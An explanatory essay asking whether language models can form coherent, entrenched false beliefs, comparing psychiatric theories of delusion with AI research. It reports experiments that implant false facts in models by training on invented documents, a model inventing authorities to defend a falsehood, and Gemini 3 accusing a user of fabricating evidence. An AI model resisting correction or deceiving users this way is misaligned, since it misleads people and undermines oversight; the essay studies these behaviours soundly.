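# Can AI systems develop coherent but entrenched false beliefs?

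## What is an entrenched false belief, and what would one look like in an AI?

An entrenched false belief is one that fits with the other things its holder says and does and survives attempts to correct it. People hold many such beliefs, and the extreme cases are the delusions that psychiatrists treat. Researchers have begun to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can develop similar beliefs.

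For example, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a language model on invented documents in which cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. In one transcript, the model's written reasoning included both temperatures and the concession that 350°F is common advice, but the model still settled on 450°F. So the training had not erased the correct figure, but producing that figure did not change the model's answer.

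Whether that counts as a belief, let alone a delusion, depends on how those words are defined, and people who work on delusions have argued about both definitions for over a century.

### What psychiatrists mean by a delusion

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers gave the classic description of delusion in 1913. *Understanding delusions* (Kiran and Chaudhury, 2009) lists his three criteria: the person holds the idea with "an incomparable subjective certainty", neither experience nor argument changes it, and its content is impossible. Later writers usually soften the third criterion to "false or impossible".

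The current diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, the DSM-5, relies mostly on the second mark. It defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", without requiring them to be false. But its glossary keeps an older definition of a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that the person holds despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes, and that the person's culture does not share.

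There are good reasons to doubt that a delusion must be false. Rodrigues and Banzato (2010), in *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology*, imagine someone who is sure the authorities are watching him, finds proof of it in every trivial event, and happens to be under investigation. His belief is true but still looks like a delusion, because the investigation has nothing to do with why he believes it. Jaspers made the same point about jealous husbands whose wives are unfaithful. A recent case report, *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, describes a patient who for six years took household expenses and changes of routine as evidence of a spouse's infidelity. Part of the suspicion later proved correct, but the report argues that the diagnosis could still be valid.

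Certainty and incorrigibility are not much more reliable as marks of delusion. Rodrigues and Banzato mention a patient who believed he had a key role in a galactic war but was never completely sure of it. Another patient had lived with a delusion of persecution for two years when her family's arguments finally persuaded her. She told them she still felt that someone was filming everything she did, but she had to agree that it was not happening. All three marks can also be present without a delusion. Kiran and Chaudhury give the example of two politicians from opposing parties. Each is utterly convinced, is unmoved by argument, and finds the other's views absurd.

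Jaspers called the three marks "external characteristics" and looked for the real difference in where a belief comes from. He held that a delusion proper arises as a direct experience of meaning that nobody can trace to the patient's earlier moods or life events. That test depends on a psychiatrist's empathy with the patient, and it is hard to see what would replace that empathy for a machine. Researchers can at least check for the external marks. "Entrenched false belief" also seems a better term than "delusion" for a language model, because it implies neither an illness nor an experience.

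### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train one. They give it billions or trillions of examples, and each time its output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its many simple processing units. The weights hold whatever the model retains from its training data. Developers then train the model to answer questions by giving it selected examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others.

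A model's weights normally stay the same during a conversation, but its context changes. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next words. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents the user has supplied, and everything the model has written so far. For many current models, that includes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the answer. The model's earlier sentences therefore become part of the input for its later ones.

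*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "AI agent" only for an AI that plans towards goals, adapts over many steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent needs tools to act, such as a web browser, a memory file or the ability to run code. A false belief that would make a chatbot give bad answers may therefore lead an agent to delete the wrong files.

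A model can acquire a false belief in two ways. Training can put the belief into the weights, in which case it can show up in any conversation. The belief can also build up within one context, in which case a new conversation starts without it unless the agent has saved it to memory.

According to Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Delusion*, most researchers agree on two features of belief: people form and revise beliefs based on evidence, and beliefs, combined with the right desires, move people to act across many situations. Imagining something has neither feature. Researchers who work on language models mostly use the second feature. When Sutradhar and Roger (2026) write in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model believes something, they mean "that it behaves as if it does". A model believes a statement in this functional sense if it consistently answers, reasons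 and acts as if the statement were true, whether or not it experiences anything.

One might object that an entrenched belief is hardly a belief, since it ignores evidence and so lacks the first feature. Philosophers have had the same argument about human delusions. Some conclude that delusions are imaginings that the patient mistakes for beliefs. Others, whom Sullivan-Bissett calls doxasticists, answer that ordinary beliefs also respond badly to evidence, and that delusions are one kind of imperfect belief among many. Under the functional sense, delusions count as beliefs, as the doxasticists hold. That seems reasonable in practice, because a model that acts on a falsehood causes the same trouble whether or not we call it a belief.

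### False, coherent and hard to correct

The question has to be about false beliefs in particular, because a model is sometimes right to hold firm, as when it refuses to concede that the Earth is flat however long a user argues. Showing that a belief is false requires evidence from outside the model, so experimenters tend to use checkable facts such as oven temperatures and dates.

Coherence is how much the false claim shapes a system's other beliefs and behavior. Psychiatrists similarly distinguish circumscribed delusions from elaborated ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) illustrates the difference with Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close. A man with a circumscribed delusion claims that a double has replaced his wife, yet he shows no concern for her and never looks for her. A woman with the same delusion about her husband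 also suspects that the impostor means to harm her, and her delusion is called elaborated because other beliefs have formed around it. If a model says 450°F when asked but writes 350°F into the next recipe, the false claim is even more isolated than the man's delusion. It is closer to the woman's if the model's recipes, oven settings and safety advice all assume 450°F.

A model resists correction when it keeps making the claim after someone argues against it, supplies the true answer or tells the model to think again. How much correction the model must resist before the claim counts as entrenched is partly a matter of choice.

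A set of beliefs can be coherent and still be false, although coherence is often a sign of truth in daily life. Witnesses whose stories are consistent, for example, are more likely to be honest. But suppose that in one set of claims, cakes bake at 350°F, a sponge needs about half an hour, and recipes that give 450°F contain a misprint. In another set, cakes bake at 450°F, a sponge needs much less time, and recipes that give 350°F are out of date. Neither set contradicts itself, and each explains why some recipes give the other temperature. They can't both be right, so consistency can't be what makes either one right. Deciding between them requires evidence from outside both sets, such as the result of baking a cake.

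The last claim in each set is the main protection against objections. An objection usually contradicts a belief only in combination with side assumptions, such as that the recipe is current or that the photograph is genuine, so giving up a side assumption always restores consistency. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* describes an example from late 2025, in which Google's model Gemini 3 assumed the year was 2024. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, the model dismissed them as fabrications and accused him of trying to trick it.

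A single side assumption can do a lot to sustain a mistake, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a system starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the year is 2024 rather than 2025, and then sees a news article dated 2025. Such articles are certain to turn up if the year is 2025, but if it is 2024, someone must have forged this one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the chance of such a forgery. If the system assumes that chance is 1 in 100, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, and the probability of 2024 drops from 90% to about 8%. If it assumes 1 in 2, the odds fall only to 4.5 to 1, and the probability of 2024 is still about 82%.

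More articles would settle the question if each needed its own forger. Ten articles, each with an even chance of being fake, would push the probability that the year is 2024 below 1%. But if the system assumes that a single prankster would forge ten articles as readily as one, all ten count for no more than the first, and the probability stays at 82% however many Karpathy adds. The calculation is correct and only the assumption about the prankster is wrong, but nothing in the system's own beliefs identifies that assumption as the error.

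In an influential account summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Max Coltheart and his colleagues hold that human delusions absorb evidence in much the same way. On this account, patients don't recognise counterevidence as such. They interpret it in light of the delusion and invent explanations to fill the gaps, much as an obstinate scientist explains away data that threaten a favourite theory. Models trained to accept false statements can behave similarly. One that Sutradhar and Roger trained invented supporting authorities for a false statement and dismissed the true account as outdated.

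### Neighbouring states

Models produce falsehoods for many reasons, most of which involve no entrenched belief. The most familiar falsehoods are hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, such as a made-up court case. Often a hallucination is little more than a guess, and the model gives a different answer on the next try. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish these guesses from errors that a model makes with high confidence, which they call delusions. They count a wrong answer as a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds the model's average confidence in its correct answers. The models they tested tended to repeat these errors when asked to reconsider.

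That is a step towards entrenchment, but how many errors count depends on how confidence is measured. For one fairly small model answering trivia questions, Xu and colleagues found that between 21% and 78% of all errors qualified. The low figure came from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and the high one from asking it how sure it was. High confidence in one trivia answer is also not evidence of coherence, because nobody has checked what else the model would say or do based on that answer.

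Ignorance of recent events is also different from an entrenched false belief. A model's training data stop at some date, and the model knows nothing about later events until someone informs it. The Gemini episode started this way. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. For a while it defended its mistake as a deluded person might. Once it had live information, it accepted the date and apologised, so if it had a false belief, that belief was not very entrenched.

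A model that lies asserts something it does not believe in the functional sense, so the false claim should not affect its reasoning or actions when there is nobody to deceive. Role-play also leaves the model's ordinary beliefs in place. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements into the instructions of an unmodified model, it sometimes went along with them, but it almost always named the instructions as its source. They scored those answers as failures to believe. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model may repeat a user's false theory with enthusiasm but drop it as soon as the user does, whereas an entrenched belief would resist change.

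These states are not sharply separated, and a model can move between them in the course of one conversation. Entrenchment also comes in degrees. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far a claim that researchers have implanted behaves like the model's ordinary knowledge. They measure it in tasks that depend on the claim only indirectly, under challenge, and in the model's internal activity. A claim can seem more like ordinary knowledge on one of these measures than on another. People's beliefs can be uneven too. The woman who conceded to her family that nobody was filming her still felt watched.

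## How do cognitive neuropsychiatrists explain delusions?

Cognitive neuropsychiatry explains psychiatric symptoms as faults in ordinary mental processes. It treats a feeling of being watched and the belief it prompts as separate problems. On the field's most influential account, a delusion needs both an abnormal input that suggests the idea (the first factor) and a failure of belief evaluation that leads the person to accept the idea or keep believing it (the second factor). The account is about people, and whether it also fits language models is a separate question.

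Researchers developed this explanation mainly by studying the Capgras delusion, the belief that a loved one has been replaced by an impostor. The delusion is rare, but it is useful to study because researchers have a good theory of where the idea comes from, which is unusual for a delusion.

### A familiar face without the feeling

Most explanations of Capgras start from a model in which the brain recognises a face by two routes. One route leads to conscious knowledge of who the person is. The other sets off a small emotional reaction through the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary functions such as sweating and heart rate. Experimenters can detect the reaction with electrodes, because sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. In healthy people, a familiar face produces a much larger skin response than a stranger's face.

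Brain damage can destroy one route and spare the other. Some people with prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces, still show a stronger skin response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that Capgras was the reverse, in which the patient knows whose face it is but the body doesn't react.

Ellis, Young and their colleagues tested the idea in 1997 and 2000, and two other groups ran similar tests. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2010) summarises the four studies. The Capgras patients' skin responses were small, and no larger for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones, whereas psychiatric patients without delusions responded more to familiar faces, as people normally do. The samples were tiny, and some studies describe a single patient. Still, the result was the same each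 time, and Ellis and Young had predicted it.

Coltheart and colleagues imagine a case to show how a missing response could lead to a delusion. A man's stroke has disconnected his face recognition from his autonomic nervous system and done no other harm. He walks into his kitchen, where he expects to find his wife, and sees her face but doesn't have the usual reaction. One hypothesis that would explain this is that the woman is a stranger who looks like his wife. Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain what one has observed.

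People can't sense most of what their autonomic nervous system does, so Coltheart and colleagues think all of this happens unconsciously. In their view, the first thing the man notices is the thought that this isn't his wife, so they write of abnormal "data" rather than "experience". In the traditional explanation, a strange conscious experience comes between the brain damage and the belief. The philosopher Garry Young objects to their revision of it in *Amending the revisionist model*.

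Researchers also disagree about what that experience would be like. Nie (2023), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion*, distinguishes three proposals. The patient may feel less warmth or familiarity than usual, may sense only that something is odd about the woman, or may have an experience that already presents her as someone else. If the experience already presents her as a stranger, the patient only has to trust it, but if he merely feels that something is odd, the theory must also explain how he comes to believe that she is an impostor.

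Patients' own reports don't settle the question. For *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (2019), Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues searched the anonymised records of a north London mental health service and found 34 people with the delusion. For 21 of them, the notes gave no reason for the belief. Six patients pointed to a physical difference in the "impostor", and only two mentioned a sense of unfamiliarity.

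The same records include cases that the two-route model doesn't explain. A missing response to a familiar face might make that person seem to be an impostor, but it can't explain why a stranger seems to have changed, because strangers' faces produce little response in anybody. Yet seven of the 34 patients believed that impostors had replaced people outside the family, including health workers, police officers and, in one case, the population of Great Britain. An earlier study in south London, using the same method, found such beliefs in 21 of 84 patients. Some of the people supposedly replaced were friends or neighbours, whose faces would also have been familiar, so the model probably leaves fewer cases unexplained than these figures suggest, but it does leave some. The problem dates back to the first patient in the literature, whom Capgras and Reboul-Lachaux described in 1923 and who thought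 that impostors had replaced the residents of Paris.

### Is a strange experience enough?

From the 1970s onwards, the psychologist Brendan Maher argued that deluded patients reason much as scientists and everyone else do, and that only their experiences are abnormal. He wrote that a delusion is "a hypothesis designed to explain unusual perceptual phenomena". This is a one-factor theory because it holds that the strange experience is the only thing wrong with the patient.

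Maher pointed out that healthy people can come up with similar ideas in a laboratory. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett (2021), in *The clinical significance of anomalous experience in the explanation of monothematic delusions*, describe one of his examples, an experiment that Torsten Nielsen published in 1963. Participants moved a hand while watching what they thought was that hand, but on some trials they were looking at another hand that moved differently. Only two of the 28 guessed that there was an artificial hand. Others said that magnetism or electricity had moved their own hand, that they were under hypnosis, or that an outside force had taken control. So even a brief odd experience can lead a healthy person to an idea very like a delusion, but the experiment doesn't show that these people would have kept the idea after someone showed them the other hand.

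The standard argument for a second factor is that some people have the abnormal input and no delusion. In 1995 Daniel Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio reported that patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which lies low down near the midline of the brain, also lack the larger skin response to familiar faces. These patients don't take their spouses for impostors. Coltheart and colleagues collected similar contrasts for other delusions:

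| Delusion | Abnormal input | People with the input but no delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capgras: an impostor has replaced a relative | Familiar faces produce no extra bodily response | Patients with ventromedial frontal damage |
| Frégoli: people the patient knows follow him in disguise | Strangers' faces produce a bodily response (a hypothesis) | A patient to whom strangers' faces seem highly familiar |
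| Cotard: "I am dead" | Nothing produces a bodily response (a hypothesis) | People with pure autonomic failure |
| Mirrored-self misidentification: the person in the mirror is a stranger | Mirrors look like windows, or the face in the mirror doesn't match the remembered one | Other patients who no longer understand mirrors, and many with prosopagnosia |
| Alien control: other people move the patient's arm | Voluntary movements no longer feel voluntary | A patient who gets no sensory feedback from movement |
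| Somatoparaphrenia: the patient's arm belongs to someone else | The left arm is paralysed | Many people with left-sided paralysis |

In each row the input closely fits the content of the delusion, which is good evidence that the input matters. The last column is supposed to show that the input isn't enough to cause the delusion, but how well it does so depends on whether the input is described correctly. For example, many people with a paralysed arm know whose arm it is, but a defender of Maher can say that the deluded patients have also lost the experience of the arm as part of their body.

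The Capgras contrast has the same weakness. The evidence that Tranel's patients weren't deluded is a personal communication from Tranel, and Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett report an objection by the philosopher Sam Wilkinson that the two groups have damage in different parts of the brain. Maher held that deluded patients have more intense and longer-lasting experiences. If so, the ventromedial patients may have a milder version of the input. Nie answers that nobody has produced evidence of such a difference, and cites a person whose conscious experience seemed to resemble that of Capgras patients but who never developed the delusion. On the present evidence, the argument for a second factor is better, but it would be much stronger if someone could compare what the two groups feel, which skin conductance doesn't measure.

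### The right frontal lobe

If belief evaluation can fail separately, it may depend on a particular part of the brain. In 2007 Coltheart and other collaborators proposed that damage to the right frontal lobe impairs it, and they expected to find this damage in every case of monothematic delusion (delusion about a single theme).

In a literature review that Currell and colleagues cite, most of the 26 Capgras patients with a physical brain disorder had damage on both sides of the brain, but when only one side was damaged, it was much more likely to be the right. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* (Schroeter, Albrecht and colleagues, 2020) follows a woman with an unusual form of Alzheimer's disease that first affects vision. Between her last two brain scans, she began to mistake her husband for a threatening stranger for about an hour a day. Over the same period, shrinkage relative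 to healthy people became detectable in two areas of her right hemisphere, one of them in the frontal lobe.

The timing is suggestive, but much else in her brain was changing. Every region the researchers measured lost tissue gradually, and by then she scored only 4 out of 30 on a standard test of mental functioning. The two-route model also requires conscious recognition of faces to be intact, and hers was impaired because she had developed prosopagnosia. She could also be talked out of her belief quite easily. When her husband telephoned their children or a friend of hers, they could usually reassure her about who he was.

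The London records don't support the idea that right-sided damage predominates. Scans showed no such pattern in either the series of 84 patients or the series of 34. But the second series is weak evidence either way, because a database reset made the more detailed MRI scans unavailable and only seven patients had CT scans. Five of those were abnormal, mostly with the diffuse changes common in old age or dementia. The patients also came from psychiatric services, and neurologists presumably see more people with visible brain damage.

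Individual cases are harder to reconcile with the strong claim. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett cite a Capgras patient who lacked the normal response to familiar faces but had no identifiable damage that could correspond to a second factor. They also cite primary erotomania, the delusion that a particular person is in love with the patient, which can last for decades without any obvious damage. Two-factor theorists have since accepted that some deluded patients may have no such damage. The second factor is then defined by what goes wrong in the patient's thinking, which might result from various kinds of damage or occur without any.

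### What Bayes' rule adds

The 2010 paper by Coltheart and colleagues tried to make that description exact. It compares two hypotheses, that the woman in the kitchen is a stranger (S) and that she is the man's wife (W), in the light of the evidence E, a familiar face without the usual reaction. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(W \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid W)}$$

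The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or how plausible an impostor was before the man saw her. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the impostor hypothesis predicts the evidence. Coltheart and colleagues argue that the missing reaction is so improbable if the woman is his wife, and so expected if she is a stranger, that the likelihood ratio outweighs the low prior odds. Believing in the impostor is then a rational response to the data, as Maher said.

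Even if the belief is rational at first, it shouldn't survive the evidence that follows. Friends say the woman is his wife, she wears a ring with his wife's initials in it, and she knows things only his wife could know. On this account, both ventromedial patients and Capgras patients initially infer that the woman is a stranger, but the ventromedial patients drop the idea when they take in the new evidence. Capgras patients have a second impairment that stops them from using new evidence to revise a belief they already hold.

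Two years later the psychologist Ryan McKay proposed a different second factor in *Delusional Inference*. He thinks patients' reasoning goes wrong at the start, through a bias towards "explanatory adequacy". They give too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the evidence and too little to how plausible it was beforehand.

The difference is easiest to see with numbers, though these are only illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the prior odds of an impostor are 1 to 10,000, and the missing reaction is 1,000 times as likely with a stranger as with a wife (a likelihood ratio of 1,000). The new odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A man who reasons correctly might feel uneasy but should conclude that this is his wife. If he ignores the prior odds and starts from even odds, he ends up at 1,000 to 1 in favour of an impostor, or 99.9%. Coltheart and colleagues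 claim that the inference is rational, which would require a likelihood ratio above 10,000. A ratio of 100,000 would make the probability of an impostor about 91%.

Suppose the woman mentions something private from their honeymoon, which his wife would be 1,000 times as likely to do as an impostor. A man who discounts this evidence might tell himself that a well-prepared impostor would have a 50% chance of knowing it, so his wife would be only twice as likely to mention it.

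| How the man reasons | Probability of an impostor after the missing reaction | After the honeymoon story, at full weight | After the honeymoon story, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the prior odds, likelihood ratio 1,000 | 9% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Counts the prior odds, likelihood ratio 100,000 | 91% | 1% | 83% |
| Ignores the prior odds, likelihood ratio 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 99.8% |

The middle row follows the account by Coltheart and colleagues, in which the ventromedial patient ends at 1% and the Capgras patient at 83%. The bottom row is an extreme form of McKay's bias. It produces the delusion immediately, but a single strong piece of contrary evidence lowers the man's confidence to 50%, and a second equally strong piece would lower it to about 0.1%. Neglecting the prior odds can therefore explain how someone forms the belief, but not, on its own, why he keeps it for years.

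The abnormal input could make up the difference, because it returns every time he looks at his wife. He shouldn't count each missing reaction as new evidence, since a single stroke would explain them all. But if he does, the case for the impostor grows as fast as his family can argue against it.

The account in the middle row has a problem with timing. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) explains McKay's objection that it is hard to see why patients could take in the abnormal data but not the contrary evidence that came later. Before the stroke, the man believed that this woman was his wife, and the missing reaction was new evidence against that belief. If he can't revise his beliefs in light of new evidence, he should have gone on believing she was his wife. The second impairment could arise after the delusion forms but before anyone argues with him, but it would be a strange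 coincidence if this happened in patient after patient.

A distinction between forming a delusion and maintaining it underlies this dispute. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015) review the options in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*. Two-factor theorists mostly agree that the abnormal input explains the delusion's content. Coltheart and colleagues think the second factor explains only why the delusion persists, while McKay thinks it also explains why the patient adopts it. The illustrative figures suggest that a complete theory must explain both stages, whether by one fault with two effects or by two faults.

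Both Bayesian models also leave out most of the explanations that the man might consider. He could conclude that he has had a stroke, or that he no longer loves his wife, and either would be more plausible than an impostor. *Delusions as explanations*, a post on the cognitive science website iCog, calls the problem of why patients pick such a poor explanation the "abductive challenge". McKay's bias only partly solves it, because a stroke would explain the missing reaction too. Parrott's *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities* suggests that Capgras patients regard more things as possible than other people do, given what they know, including an impostor, which most people would never consider.

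### The case against a second factor

Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett defend a version of Maher's view in which a strange experience is the only clinically abnormal cause of a delusion. They accept that delusions have other causes, as every belief does. Patients may reason badly, but no worse than people without delusions often do.

Much of their case is criticism of each candidate for the second factor. The best-known candidate is a tendency to jump to conclusions, which psychologists measure with two jars of beads. One jar holds 85 red beads for every 15 yellow ones, and the other holds the reverse. Participants see beads drawn from one jar until they are confident which jar it is. People with delusions tend to decide after fewer beads. But after two red beads in a row, the probability that they came from the mostly red jar is already about 97%, so an early decision is hardly irrational.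 As Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett point out, the deluded participants came closer to Bayesian reasoning on average than the controls, who were too cautious. People who jump to conclusions should also be quick to abandon them when new evidence arrives, but Capgras patients hold on to their delusion.

The idea that a belief evaluation system is damaged also fits some facts poorly. Many patients admit their belief sounds preposterous, which suggests they can still judge how plausible it is. Some eventually give it up. One patient, RY, thought only his father was an impostor, although he must have known other people well. RY had distrusted his father before the accident that preceded his delusion. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett think ordinary motives and suspicions like RY's may explain most of what the second factor was supposed to explain.

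They also question whether there is only one rational response to a strange experience. If two people can reasonably disagree about how far to trust their senses over everything else they know, one may form the delusion and the other may not, without any abnormality in either. A normal response can also be irrational. Believers in conspiracy theories ignore a great deal of evidence, and psychologists usually explain them without supposing that anything is clinically wrong. In *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024) later extended the comparison and concluded that single-theme delusions in general aren't pathological as beliefs, even if the experiences behind them are.

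Nie has replied twice. In the 2023 paper, he argues that a strange feeling can't by itself explain why patients prefer the impostor explanation to better ones that are readily available. Most of them also know that it is a bad explanation. When Andrew Young asked Capgras patients what they would think if he said that an impostor had replaced his wife, they often answered that the claim would be absurd or a sign that he had gone mad. Nie also denies that delusions work like conspiracy theories. Conspiracy theorists explain contrary evidence away as part of the plot, but Nie thinks deluded patients often recognise that the evidence contradicts their belief and keep believing it.

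That contrast is less clear than he makes it. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (Corlett, Honey and Fletcher, 2016) gives the example of a Capgras patient who sees relatives greet his wife warmly and says that of course they hug her, because "they're in on it". A conspiracy theorist would reason the same way. Probably some patients reason this way and others don't.

*One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion* (Nie, 2025) compares the evidence for the two theories. Skin conductance studies support the abnormal input that two-factor theorists describe. Their candidates for the second factor, such as a bias against disconfirming evidence or impaired working memory, are at least associated with delusions. One-factor theorists need a more "profound" experience, for which there is no neuropsychological evidence. Nie concedes that association isn't causation, and says he is defending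 the search for a missing factor rather than the two-factor theory in particular.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that the input is abnormal, that many people would respond to it differently, and that something about the individual explains the delusional response. They disagree over whether this factor lies outside the normal range, and Nie observes that there is no agreed account of the normal range of reasoning. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett accept that a particular patient may have a severe deficit in belief evaluation, and deny only that every deluded patient must have one.

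### Prediction errors

A third group of theories attributes both the strange experience and the bad reasoning to a single process. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts its next input and uses any mismatch, or prediction error, to correct its picture of the world. It gives more weight to errors it treats as precise, meaning reliable. If it treats random noise as a precise error, trivial events start to seem important and to need an explanation. Bortolotti and Miyazono give the example of someone who notices the colours of the doors on a street and comes to believe that the pattern is a secret message from an unknown organisation.

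They also describe an experiment in which people learned which foods caused allergic reactions in an imaginary patient, while a scanner measured activity in the right prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In healthy participants, this area was much more active when a prediction failed than when it came true. In people with schizophrenia and delusions, the difference was smaller, as though even correct predictions were surprising. Corlett and colleagues found that this abnormality was associated with more severe delusions in patients in their first episode of psychosis, and that ketamine, a drug that can cause delusion-like ideas, produced a similar pattern in healthy volunteers. These results are some of the better evidence that the right frontal lobe is involved in delusions, although they come mostly from studies of schizophrenia, not Capgras.

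Learning too readily doesn't seem to explain why a belief won't change, and Corlett and colleagues admit that their original 2007 theory didn't address this. They now suggest that the delusion brings relief, because a specific fear is easier to live with than a vague one, and so patients go over it repeatedly. Challenging the belief makes the patient recall it again, which may strengthen the memory instead of weakening it.

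Corlett and colleagues call the conflict between prediction-error theory and two-factor theory "more apparent than real". They picture the brain as a hierarchy, with perception at the lower levels, abstract belief at the higher ones, and prediction errors at every level. A fault at a low level would produce the strange experience, and the same kind of fault at a high level would impair belief evaluation. Prediction-error theorists therefore describe the mechanism behind the failures of mental function that two-factor theorists identify.

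This is persuasive up to a point, but the theories do conflict. Corlett and colleagues also write that enough disruption at either level can result in delusions, whereas two-factor theorists hold that an abnormal input alone never does. A prediction-error theorist would presumably say that the ventromedial patients' disruption was too mild. That is very close to Maher's reply, and it needs the same missing evidence about how strong the abnormal input is in each group.

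### One theme or many

Two-factor theorists have to explain why a patient with poor belief evaluation doesn't believe many other false things. Some patients are strikingly normal outside their delusion. WI, a man with the Cotard delusion that he was dead, took a test on whether 30 famous people were alive and, if not, in which decade they had died. He did as well as healthy people of his age and education.

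The usual answer is that the impairment in evaluating beliefs is too mild to cause delusions by itself. Most false ideas come up once and meet immediate objections, but the Capgras patient gets the same wrong signal every time his wife walks in. With weak evaluation, the repeated signal is enough to produce a delusion on that one subject. This answer works well enough for WI, but it makes the second factor hard to detect independently, because the patient will pass most reasoning tests unrelated to the delusion.

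Delusions on many themes, which are common in schizophrenia, are less puzzling because a general bias in reasoning, or a general tendency to find trivial events significant, would affect many topics at once. Bias theories and prediction-error theories both started from schizophrenia, whereas two-factor theories started from single delusions after brain damage. But two-factor theorists maintain that their explanation of Capgras still applies when it occurs in schizophrenia.

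That extension matters because Capgras is usually not a patient's only delusion. Of the 34 patients whom Currell and colleagues found, 25 had other delusions as well, and six months after the delusion was identified, 23 had a diagnosis in the group that includes schizophrenia. A patient who also thinks that the neighbours are plotting against him may find an impostor in the house less implausible to begin with. His prior odds are then no longer 1 to 10,000, so one delusion may partly explain another.

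## Does the two-factor account carry over to language models?

Psychologists developed the two-factor account by studying patients, and nobody seems to have published a version of it for language models, though there is related work. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), by de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, compares model errors with hallucinations and with confabulation, which is filling gaps in memory with invented stories. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) adapts a different psychiatric theory, which treats a disorder as a network of symptoms that sustain one another. The closest work is a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, described by Xu and colleagues, of AI systems that learn by trial and error. One component proposes targets and another assesses them, as stand-ins for forming a belief and evaluating it, and a mismatch between the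 two resembles a delusion.

Applying the two factors to language models is therefore a hypothesis, and it needs models to have beliefs in the first place.

### Can a model believe anything?

The functional view of belief owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who judged attributions of belief by whether they help predict what a system will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions or bets. A model that puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30% should accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has it and loses one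 if not, but refuse the same bet if it wins only two.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose choices often changed when the same decision was presented as a bet.

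This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for capable models, at least in one-off decisions. It doesn't show how well their beliefs hold up under argument. Some philosophers would also require more than successful prediction before attributing beliefs to a model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that psychofunctionalists, who define belief by its role in human psychology, may deny that systems built so differently from humans have beliefs.

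Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead, for a pattern of activity that marks statements as true or false. Researchers search for such patterns with truth probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards, each of which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

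- **Accuracy:** the pattern is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives compatible verdicts on rephrased, negated and combined statements.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to write. If researchers push the pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

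One standard alone is too weak. An earlier probe sorted true from false statements about common facts with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France."

The accuracy standard doesn't rule out delusions, because it applies only to questions the model should get right. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs because researchers need to know how a model represents what it gets right before they can spot a mistake represented in the same way. By these standards, a deluded model would be right about most things and would treat one falsehood the same way it treats what it knows. WI, the patient who knew which celebrities were alive but thought he himself was dead, fits that description.

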